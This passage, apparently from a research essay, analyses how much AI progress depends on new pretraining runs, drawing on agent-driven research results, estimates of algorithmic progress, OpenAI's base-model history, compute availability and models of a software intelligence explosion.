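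In one of its examples, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service a thousandfold. In another, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to one obscure debugging setting, which would normally take a person two or three days. The 800 fixes helped customers of existing models, while the second repair helped whatever Anthropic was training at the time. Neither was a discovery about AI that an outsider with the weights could copy, but the second kind of work makes every new recipe cheaper to develop.

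According to Anthropic, people still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It tested this partly with 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed a better next step than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had gone wrong, these percentages are more useful for comparing models with each other than with people.

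The system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports that OpenAI tested the model on the NanoGPT speedrun with a single H100 for less than a day, as Prime Intellect notes. METR's agents each had 32 H100s for up to five days, so a poor score on OpenAI's test would show only what the model can do with very little compute.

### The results side by side

| Finding | Kind | Works on existing weights? | Largest test |
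|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch: 11% less training time | Settings and small architecture changes | Mostly no; some help in further training | nanochat with 24 layers |
| Autoresearch, second round: another 8% | Settings and two new components | Only after further training | nanochat |
| Recursive: same loss 1.3 times as fast | Architecture | Only after further training | nanochat |
| Four speedrun records by agents | Training software, schedule, architecture | Mostly no | 124 million weights |
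| METR's agent runs: 1% to 1.5% faster | Schedule and data loading | No | 124 million weights |
| Anthropic's test: training code 52 times as fast | Training software | Only in further training | A small model |
| AlphaEvolve: Gemini kernel 23% faster | Kernel | Yes, on suitable chips | Gemini's training |
| AlphaEvolve: FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster | Kernel | Yes, on suitable chips | One kernel |
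| KernelEvolve: 1.5 to 2 times as fast | Kernel | Yes, on suitable chips | Meta's production workloads |
| AlphaFold kernel: 4% faster | Kernel | Yes | One kernel on an H100 |
| Recursive: kernel score from 0.699 to 0.754 | Kernel | Yes, if the kernel is used to run the model | 235 tasks |
| AlphaEvolve: 0.7% of computing recovered | Data-center software | Independent of the model | All of Google's data centers |
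| AlphaEvolve: simpler circuit | Chip design | Needs new chips | An upcoming Google chip |
| Weak-to-strong training: PGR of 0.97 | Fine-tuning method | Yes, after fine-tuning | 4 billion weights; a related method showed no clear gain on Sonnet 4 |

The rows can't be added up because a 4% faster kernel and a PGR of 0.97 have no common unit. Counting them would also be misleading, because four of the rows come from one company's page and two come from an entire speedrun competition.

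Only the kernel and data-center rows have evidence from full-scale use. The recipe discoveries all come from models that cost between less than a dollar and a few dozen dollars to train, and a large laboratory would care most about whether they hold at scale. Most of the gains are modest. The exceptions are Anthropic's test, which started from slow code, and the weak-to-strong result, whose gain was not measurable on the one production model in the study.

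### Agents work where answers are cheap to check

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a quick score for each trial. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve suits areas where progress can be measured clearly and systematically, and Wen and colleagues chose their problem because a test can grade the outcome. Karpathy expects agents to be able to work on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient stand-in. The published tasks all met this requirement before an agent worked on them.

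The cost of checking depends enormously on size. One attempt at the speedrun uses eight H100s for about 86 seconds, which costs around 40 cents at $2 an hour. If 700 experiments each had to train a model at larger scale, the bill would grow quickly:

| Size of each experiment | Cost of one | Cost of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | about $0.40 | about $270 |
| A 4-billion-weight model, as in LinMix | $3,400 | $2.4 million |
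| A run of 10²⁵ FLOP | $10 million to $23 million | $7 billion to $16 billion |

The last figure is more than the $5 billion OpenAI spent on all its research compute in 2024. No laboratory would test 700 ideas that way. METR likewise says that the performance of a frontier pretraining method may not be clear until millions of dollars have been spent on compute.

Karpathy proposes letting agents tune small models and then testing the best ideas on larger and larger ones. This works for ideas that help about equally at every size, but the agents would probably drop many scale-dependent ideas in the first round.

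Published results are also selective, because teams report their successes but not the failures behind them. A lab with a much better pretraining recipe has a strong commercial reason to keep it secret, but it can announce a faster kernel for an open library without hurting its business. The models may also have been trained on some of the answers. When METR started agents from an older speedrun record, it found that later improvements had leaked into the models' training data.

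These filters bias the sample in opposite directions. The speedrun and nanochat results make agents look like recipe specialists because training a tiny model is a cheap and popular test, while secrecy and the cost of checking hide recipe discoveries at the scale where they matter. The sample therefore can't show what share of agents' discoveries need a fresh pretraining run, or whether agents are better at one class of discovery than another. It also can't show whether an agent could find something as important as the transformer, because no published experiment has given an agent enough compute to recognize such a discovery.

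However, discoveries that work on an existing model are easier for an agent to check. The agent can test them on that model, at any size, with little more compute than the retrofit takes. METR expects that work on post-training, on running models and on drawing out abilities they already have will take few resources to verify, even at the frontier. Wen and colleagues only had to fine-tune a model that Anthropic already had to find that their method did little for Sonnet 4. Testing Karpathy's 20 changes at that size would take two pretraining runs, one with the changes and one without.

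## How much past progress needed a new base model

People have been improving language models for much longer than AI agents have, so the human record is better evidence of what share of progress needs a new pretraining run. Researchers have measured how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. OpenAI also reportedly built its flagship models on a single base model for about a year and a half, which is close to an experiment in how much progress is possible without a new base model.

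### How fast the required compute has fallen

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on Wikitext and Penn Treebank, two collections of text that researchers use to test how well a model predicts the next word. The compute needed to reach a set score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8 times a year, which most people round to 3. The estimate covers pretraining only. Over the same period, growth in compute improved the models more than better methods did.

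Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, has since cast doubt on such figures in an Epoch AI newsletter post on software progress. With newer data, the interval for the yearly gain widened to between 1.5 and 64. In one of his papers, Ho assumed that software improves steadily with time alone, which treats all laboratories' methods as equally good at any given time. Researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

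Most of the other estimates Ho collected are higher. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also found a gain of about 3x a year, but a 2025 study by Ho and others found 6x with its main method and 20x with another. Ho's best guess is 10x a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He says he might guess differently on another day.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest of the main estimates. MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. For each level of ability, it took the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and fit a line through them. It used Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the company Artificial Analysis. The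 compute needed fell by a factor of about 60 a year based on a weighted average of the lines, and 16 based on the median. For the following year, MIRI forecast a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64, with updated data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 2 to 40 |
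| Ho and others (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho's best guess (2026) | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI (2025) | Catching up, including post-training, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | Forecast: 2 to 200 |

Fitting lines to a handful of models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold efficiency gain repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million.

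Catch-up estimates also make distilled models look cheaper than they are, because the count usually includes the student's training and leaves out the teacher's.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, raised three other problems. Developers tune newer models more heavily for benchmarks, benchmark questions leak into training data over time, and newer models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The post's author agreed that the first two were important limitations. He questioned the third, arguing that nobody would exclude transformers from an older study because they were a new method. But he granted that reasoning models may use more compute when they run, which makes them hard to compare with models that answer without reasoning first.

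A comparison of two OpenAI models gives a lower figure. The open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but does far better on the MMLU knowledge test. According to Ho, the difference implies a 2- to 5-fold gain per year.

Some of the estimates also agree without confirming each other, because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures of 3 to 4 times a year: the pretraining estimate by Ho and colleagues, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure based on the price of using open models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

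### What developers added after training

These rates don't separate gains that need a new base model from gains that don't. The 2023 survey *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* covers only the second kind, from techniques that developers add after pretraining. It includes no new experiments and relies on published cases where a model with an enhancement beat a plain model trained with more compute. It uses the ratio of their training compute as a lower limit on the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain.

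Toolformer fine-tuned a model of about 6 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, this took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 0.1% of the 1.5 × 10²² FLOP used in pretraining. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-3, which took 20 times as much compute, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, so its gain on those tests was equivalent to more than 20 times the pretraining compute. It showed no significant gain on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

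The survey sorted enhancements into five kinds, and the table has an example of each:

| Kind | Example | Gain where it helped | Retrofit cost | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding (a program that organizes the model's work) | An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 in coding | None | About 80 times |
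| Choosing among answers | Better selection from thousands of code samples | About 6 | 0.45% | Under 2 times |
| Fine-tuning data | Coding puzzles that the model writes and solves itself | Over 22 in coding | 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. From these numbers alone, it seems a model's owner could achieve most progress without a new pretraining run.

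But a gain of 20 in arithmetic doesn't make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the compute, because extra pretraining usually helps with almost everything. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early use of human feedback, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. The survey's researchers didn't have high confidence in any single estimate, and they didn't add the gains together because they didn't know how much the enhancements overlap. They also found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

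A model's owner can also benefit from each enhancement only once. In 2023, tools and step-by-step reasoning were additions to a finished model. Developers now train models to use both, so the owner of a 2026 model would gain little from rediscovering them.

The largest addition since the survey is reasoning training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The estimate was about 9 times as much on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Across several models and tests, the gain was around 10 times, though individual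 estimates ranged from about 1 to 100. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

Part of that gain comes from longer thinking when the model runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI compared both modes with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold and the two parts multiply, each contributes about threefold. This estimate assumes that 3.7 Sonnet was 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. It also depends on how long the model thinks, since extended thinking made it produce 10 to 20 times as much text.

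Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined. Scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points, but benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning models do best on such tasks.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim that OpenAI built all its recent flagship models, including o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, on the GPT-4o base model. They attribute 18 months of gains entirely to post-training and larger amounts of reinforcement learning. They state this as fact without naming a source.

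OpenAI trained a larger base model, GPT-4.5, during this period. But for GPT-5 it scaled up post-training on a smaller model, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The next complete retraining was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*.

OpenAI's statements indicate that GPT-5.5 has a new base model but are less clear about the models before it. Before the release, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the coming model, codenamed Spud, was a new base that contained perhaps two years of research. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) confirms that Spud became GPT-5.5. When Kantrowitz asked why the models had improved so much in December 2025, Brockman answered, "A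 lot of it is about the better base models." He didn't name a model, but he was probably referring to GPT-5.2, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December.

These accounts could all be true if GPT-5.2 used the old base after a large amount of continued pretraining. Kourabi and Patel write that when an OpenAI model knows about more recent events than its predecessor, it is because OpenAI continued pretraining the existing model. A company could reasonably call the result a better base, and a journalist could still say that OpenAI hadn't fully retrained one. But GPT-5.2 may instead have had a new base, in which case SemiAnalysis was wrong about the last part of the series.

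That uncertainty matters because the biggest measured improvement falls exactly there. GDPval is an OpenAI test in which experts compare a model's work with that of human professionals in 44 occupations. The score is the share of tasks on which the model's work is as good or better:

| Model | Release | GDPval score | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% | GPT-4o's, according to SemiAnalysis |
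| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | GPT-4o's according to SemiAnalysis; possibly improved or new |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | New |

The GDPval scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 come from a post by Willison, and the GPT-5.5 score comes from The Next Web. Near the top of a scale, odds are easier to compare than percentages. The odds of matching or beating the professional rose 3.8-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 and 2.3-fold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, the score rose from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 to 52.9% for GPT-5.2. If SemiAnalysis is right, the larger GDPval gain, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, needed no new base model.

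GPT-5.5 also scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software problems. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 across its tests while using fewer tokens and matching its speed per token. Some of the benefit of a new base model may therefore be that it does work of the same quality with fewer tokens, which benchmark scores don't show.

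Even if SemiAnalysis is right about the base, comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 is a poor way to measure how much the new base contributed. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 between the two, so some of the improvement came before the new base. GPT-5.5 also had its own post-training, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of that training from the effect of the new base.

Improving models on an old base also took a lot of compute. Meta used a trillion tokens of continued pretraining for a recent coding model, and Kourabi and Patel expect that OpenAI uses 5 to 10 times as many. That would be a third to two thirds of the tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Reinforcement learning took further compute. Retrofitting the later models could easily have taken ten times as much compute as anything in the 2023 survey, and an actor with a small cluster could not copy that work.

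Models built on the old base may also have benefited indirectly from new pretraining runs. For example, o3's weights came from an older run, but Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled it from GPT-4.5, which came from a new one.

Nobody knows how much better OpenAI's models could have been if it had replaced its base model every few months. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from larger pretraining runs in the same period, and that OpenAI had problems with pretraining that it has since fixed. OpenAI may have stayed with GPT-4o's base partly because its attempts to replace it went badly. The two years of research that Brockman mentioned suggest that useful discoveries had piled up in the meantime, and that the flagship models could use only those that worked on the old weights.

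### Turning the rates into a share

The yearly rates allow a more general estimate, again calculated with logarithms. If software as a whole makes training 10 times as efficient each year, and 3 of that comes from pretraining, everything else contributes 10 ÷ 3, or 3.3. The share that needs pretraining is then

log 3 ÷ log 10 = 0.48

or 48%. The number depends heavily on which estimates go into it:

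| Yearly gain from pretraining | Yearly gain from everything | Pretraining's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 48% |
| 3 | 20 | 37% |
| 3 | 50 | 28% |
| 6 | 10 | 78% |
| 3 | 2 | 158%, which is impossible |

The rows use the earlier estimates, with 2 as the bottom of Ho's interval. The impossible result in the last row shows the risk of combining estimates from different studies. The 3 comes from tests of next-word prediction up to 2023, while the 10 is a guess about recent models, including their reasoning. Ho suspects that progress may have sped up since post-training became important, so the earlier pretraining rate may be wrong for the later period.

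One other figure seems to support the 48%. Anthropic once estimated in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, that post-training alone gave a gain of 3 times a year. Multiplying that by 3 for pretraining gives 9, which is close to Ho's 10, and each would then account for half of the gain. But Anthropic called its estimate informal and gave no reasoning for it.

Gains from pretraining research don't always need a new base model, since better data and optimizers also work in continued pretraining, though with drawbacks. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's small experiments, data accounted for about two thirds of the progress in pretraining. If that held at scale, about 32 of the 48 percentage points would come from data, and a model's owner could get some of that gain without training a new base model.

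### Why the shares don't add up

The calculation assumes that the two kinds of gain are independent. If they overlap, pretraining's share depends on the order in which the gains are counted. In an invented example, a year of pretraining research gives a fivefold gain by itself and post-training research a fourfold gain, but together they give a tenfold gain rather than twentyfold, because some of the abilities are the same. Pretraining's share is then 70% if it is counted first (log 5 ÷ log 10), but 40% if it is counted last, because it adds only a factor of 2.5 (10 ÷ 4).

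The gains can also reinforce each other. Brockman told Kantrowitz that every step in producing a model multiplies, and that a better base learns faster in reinforcement learning because it makes fewer mistakes. In that case, pretraining and post-training research might each give only a 2x gain alone but a 10x gain together. Removing either one would then lose 70% of the progress, measured on a log scale, so the two shares would add up to 140%.

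There is evidence that some improvements overlap while others reinforce each other. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's experiments, better data and better model recipes together gained much less than their separate gains combined. The 2023 survey found that step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more, so how much a prompt helps depends partly on the model's pretraining.

For someone who has a model but can't pretrain another, the relevant share of progress is the part that would be lost without pretraining research if everything else stayed the same. That share is 40% in the overlapping example and 70% in the reinforcing one. To measure it, a laboratory would have to apply the same post-training to an old and a new base model and publish both results.

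The benefit of some discoveries depends on the size of the training run, so a yearly rate of progress also mixes the effect of new discoveries with that of larger runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a test of this dependence on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million weights. It classes layer normalization as an improvement that helps models of every size.

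Suppose a laboratory discovers nothing new but makes its training runs five times as large each year, as frontier developers have done. If its architecture's gain over an older one grows with training compute C as C^0.39, as the transformer's gain over the LSTM does, the gain rises by a factor of 5^0.39, or 1.9, every year. A study comparing the laboratory's models with the older architecture could report this as progress in software. On a log scale, 1.9 is more than half of a yearly gain of 3. The laboratory would get this increase without new research, but only by training a new base model each year.

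The exponent comes from tiny models, so the real effect could be much smaller. But it means that the share of progress that needed a new base model is different from the share that needed a discovery about pretraining, and the estimates of Ho and colleagues can't separate the two.

An average share for each year can also be misleading because the gains from pretraining research arrive unevenly. Gundlach and colleagues, who trace most of the gain they calculated to the transformer, describe progress as long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. A developer who already had a good transformer would have missed little by not pretraining again during one of the quiet periods, but one who kept using a good LSTM after the transformer appeared would have missed almost all of the gain.

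## Would an actor without a large cluster leave discoveries unused?

A developer that can't replace its base model loses whatever pretraining research would have added. It is a short step from there to a stronger claim about someone who holds a strong model's weights and has AI agents doing research, but owns too few chips to pretrain. The argument runs as follows:

1. The actor cannot run large pretraining.
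2. Most valuable discoveries pay off only through a large pretraining run.
3. No cheaper route delivers the same gains.
4. So most of what the actor's agents discover will sit unused.

Each of the three premises is partly wrong, although the conclusion would follow if they held. The conclusion also doesn't distinguish between a discovery that someone uses in three years and one that nobody ever uses.

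### Renting or building a cluster

Many AI chips are outside the leading laboratories. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta used roughly 15% of the world total. These five developers therefore probably had less than half of the total, though Epoch AI describes the estimates as more tentative than its usual work.

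A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy a small part of the rest. At Grok 4's ratio of chip-hours to FLOP, it would take about 49 million chip-hours, or 23,000 H100s running for three months. If the chips ran at a quarter of peak speed, it would take 52,000 H100s over the same period, which is about 0.3% of 16 million.

Those chips are already in use, however, by smaller language-model companies and by companies that run open-weight models, recommend videos or generate images, and the actor would have to outbid them. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Very large clusters do come up for rent, though. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data center equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, plus part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. At Grok 4's efficiency, Colossus 1 could finish a run of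 10²⁶ FLOP in a week, and a week's rent under that deal is at most $290 million.

The share of AI compute available to others may shrink. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough for more than 40 training runs at $225 million each.

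An actor could also buy chips and build its own cluster. Installation is fairly quick. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported in May 2025 that it started earning money from hardware about three months after receiving it, and by late 2025 this took only weeks. Getting the chips is harder, because the largest buyers order years ahead and governments restrict exports to some countries.

Whether the first premise holds therefore depends mostly on the actor's budget. It holds for the research group with $100,000 and the open-model developer with $2 million. A company with $140 million a year could afford one run if it gave up most of its other research. A government or a large company outside AI could pay for several runs, but it would also need a training recipe, and developing one costs several times as much as the final run.

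### What the actor would choose to research

The premise that most valuable discoveries need a large run is based on what researchers at organizations with large clusters have found. Someone without a large cluster would probably look for discoveries that don't need such a run.

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, an idea now called induced innovation. Daron Acemoglu's later work on directed technical change adds an opposing incentive to invent things that use plentiful inputs, because those inventions have a larger market. Which incentive is stronger depends on how easily producers can replace one input with the other.

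An actor who has the weights but few chips has two reasons to favor other discoveries over recipes for large runs. Its pretraining compute is scarce, so methods that avoid pretraining, such as retrofits and distillation, become more valuable. It can also copy the trained model freely, which makes better prompts, tools, fine-tuning and kernels more valuable. The actor can steer its research toward these methods simply by choosing which score its agents try to improve.

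This choice also suits agents, which have done best where checking results takes few resources. For the same reason, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help more with running models efficiently and drawing out their existing abilities than with architectures. They base this prediction on first principles and have yet to add directed technical change to their economic models.

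Some teams with small budgets still study questions whose answers they can't apply at scale. LinMix, for example, used about 51,000 GPU-hours to study data mixtures, a part of the training recipe that its own team could never use in a large run. Academics publish for others to use, so they have less reason to avoid such questions. The tendency to avoid them should be strongest in an actor that keeps its results to itself.

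But steering the agents toward usable discoveries leaves them a smaller pool of ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a simple case in which overall efficiency A depends on two processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Let A₁ be the efficiency of pretraining, which the actor can't improve, and A₂ the efficiency of everything else. If the two start out equal, doubling A₂ raises overall efficiency A by a third, and making A₂ ten times as good raises A by 82%. No improvement to A₂ can more than double A, so progress is fast at first and then stalls. This limit applies only if the costs of pretraining and everything else add up. If the two kinds of gain multiply instead, as the yearly rates of progress in pretraining and post-training seem to, the actor can keep improving but misses the gains from pretraining.

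Some methods also have limited room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency, which can at most double. They also note that many researchers have informally observed diminishing returns from agents' optimization work.

Post-training probably has more room, but how much is uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how many times AI software doubles in quality each time cumulative research effort doubles. Counting post-training raises one of its intermediate estimates from 2.8 to about 4, but the paper warns that returns to post-training might diminish strongly if the base model stays the same. OpenAI's 18 months of progress, reportedly on GPT-4o's base model, suggests that a company with a great deal of compute can keep improving for some time before reaching the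 limit.

If the actor steers its agents well, few of their discoveries will go unused. It will still miss the discoveries its agents never looked for, a loss that is harder to see but can be just as large.

### Cheaper routes to the same gains

Retrofits and distillation both avoid the need for a large run, but they deliver some kinds of gain much better than others. A method that trains models twice as efficiently can be used to make an equally good model that is cheaper to run, or a better model at the same cost. Eth and Davidson (2025) draw this distinction in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and describe the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly the first.

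An actor without a large cluster can get a good share of the savings in running costs. It can convert its model to sparse attention with a few percent of the original training compute or less, and distill a smaller model with a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher. It mostly can't get a more capable model, because retrofitting a large gain in training efficiency takes nearly as much compute as a new run, and distilled models seldom outperform their teachers.

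Forethought has rough estimates of how much that matters when the model's job is to do research. It measures a software improvement by how many extra copies of the model, running on the same chips, it would be worth. Doubling training efficiency and using the gain to train a better model is worth about two doublings in the number of copies, based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using the same gain to run the model with less compute is worth only half a doubling to one doubling. On a log scale, an actor without a large cluster would therefore get between a quarter and a half of what a laboratory with one gets, although converting quality into a number of copies involves a lot of guesswork.

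The argument also overlooks ways the actor could benefit from the discovery through other people's work. If another developer trains a model with a similar recipe and releases the weights, the actor can get the gain by downloading them. The actor can also take its recipe to someone who has the chips, as Cursor did when it began training a new base model with SpaceXAI, or publish the recipe for others to use. These options fail if the actor insists on secrecy or if nobody with a cluster wants to cooperate, and the actor cannot control when the next open model appears.

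### How long a recipe would have to wait

A pretraining recipe stays usable while its owner waits for compute, but it can lose value. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that algorithms that suit a model of GPT-2's size might be bad for one of GPT-4's size. A newer recipe may also replace the old one before anyone uses it. In that case the discovery is never used, but its owner loses little.

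How long the wait lasts can be calculated. Suppose the actor can afford a run with one fiftieth of the compute that went into the model it holds. The run will match that model once recipes have become 50 times as efficient. If they improve by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

T = ln 50 ÷ ln g

The wait is 3.6 years at g = 3 times a year and 1.7 years at g = 10. AI chips have also historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the same budget buys 1.3 times as much compute as the year before, and the wait falls to ln 50 ÷ ln(1.3g).

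| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Wait from recipes alone | Wait with cheaper chips as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 9.6 years | 5.9 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 3.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 4 | Dario Amodei's guess | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 | Anson Ho's best guess, all training | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 | MIRI, catching up | 1.0 years | 0.9 years |

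(The rate of 1.5 is how Cunningham and colleagues report Gundlach's results at small scale. They give 2.5 for frontier scale.)

The rate of 3 suits this actor best, because the faster rates include post-training gains. The actor can apply those to the model it already has, so they don't help a new run overtake that model. The faster rates are more relevant to someone who starts without a model and wants to reach a given level of ability.

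A teacher, a growing budget or faster discovery would shorten the wait. In the earlier example, distilling from a teacher lowered the gain needed from 50 times to 10 times, which cuts the wait to 2.1 years if recipes improve threefold a year. With cheaper chips and a budget that doubled every year, the wait without a teacher would be 1.9 years. If AI agents doubled the pace of discovery everywhere, recipes would gain in six months what now takes a year, and every figure in the third column would halve.

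The delay would be longer if a recipe's gain grows with the size of the run as fast as the transformer's gain over the LSTM did. A factor of 50 in the actor's small run would then correspond to about 230 at the frontier, which takes 5 years to reach at 3 times a year. Rising prices for GPU-hours also delay the run, and the 30% increase in early 2026 offset about a year of savings from cheaper chips. If the actor keeps training its old model on better data in the meantime, the new run has to surpass a stronger model.

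These waits are for matching a model that already exists. Meanwhile, its developer keeps training newer models, using the same published discoveries and a growing supply of chips. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would grow about 300-fold in 3.6 years. An actor that started 50 times behind and did not increase its compute would then be 15,000 times behind the newest run. It could catch up only by increasing its compute faster than the leader, and at tenfold a year against the leader's fivefold, that would take 5.6 years.

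Epoch AI doubts that the leaders can keep increasing their compute fourfold each year. Once they use most of the world's AI compute, that growth would require spending on chips and data centers to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A slowdown would help actors with less compute.

Whether the growing gap matters depends on the actor's aim. A company competing for customers needs to be close to the frontier, so a recipe that arrives three years late is of little use. Someone who wants one particular ability only needs to reach a fixed level. Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, uses the example of biological weapons. If software progress is fast enough, he argues, novices will be able to train a dangerously helpful model themselves soon after the leaders can. At threefold progress a year, though, someone with a fiftieth of the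 compute would still be years behind.

### When discoveries feed back into research

A delay slows research more if AI agents are doing it, because a better model would have made the next discoveries sooner. Researchers have mostly studied this feedback for a leading laboratory, in the scenario where AI has taken over all AI research and only software improves. Eth and Davidson name two main obstacles to accelerating progress in that scenario. The laboratory's fixed supply of compute limits how many experiments it can run, and each new generation of models takes months to train. They think the laboratory can work around both, because better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

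In a note for Forethought, Tom Davidson examines the second obstacle in two ways, starting with a short theoretical argument. His rough median estimate is that software must double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If the laboratory also has to retrain, doubling the overall pace requires halving the training time too. It can do that by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model on half the compute, instead of training a better one. It therefore needs six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, a much larger proportional increase.

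His second approach is the pair of spreadsheet models mentioned earlier, which measure the time until software becomes infinitely efficient, with and without retraining. He varied how quickly progress accelerates and how long the first training run takes:

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, first run takes 100 days | With retraining, first run takes 30 days |
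|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long in the spreadsheet, compared with 20% longer in the theoretical argument. Davidson attributes the difference to when the laboratory shortens its training runs. The theoretical argument assumes the laboratory shortens them gradually as progress speeds up, so they are already short when AI takes over the research. In the spreadsheet, AI takes over suddenly while runs still last 100 days, and retraining causes more delay the more sudden the change is.

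The later Forethought report, which assumes that training runs shorten gradually, found that retraining has almost no effect on the probability of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one, which was 57% with retraining and 56% without. Retraining also slows the later decline in progress, because a laboratory can return to longer runs once discoveries come more slowly. The report doesn't separate improvements in pretraining from those in post-training, so it can't show what happens to an actor who has only post-training improvements.

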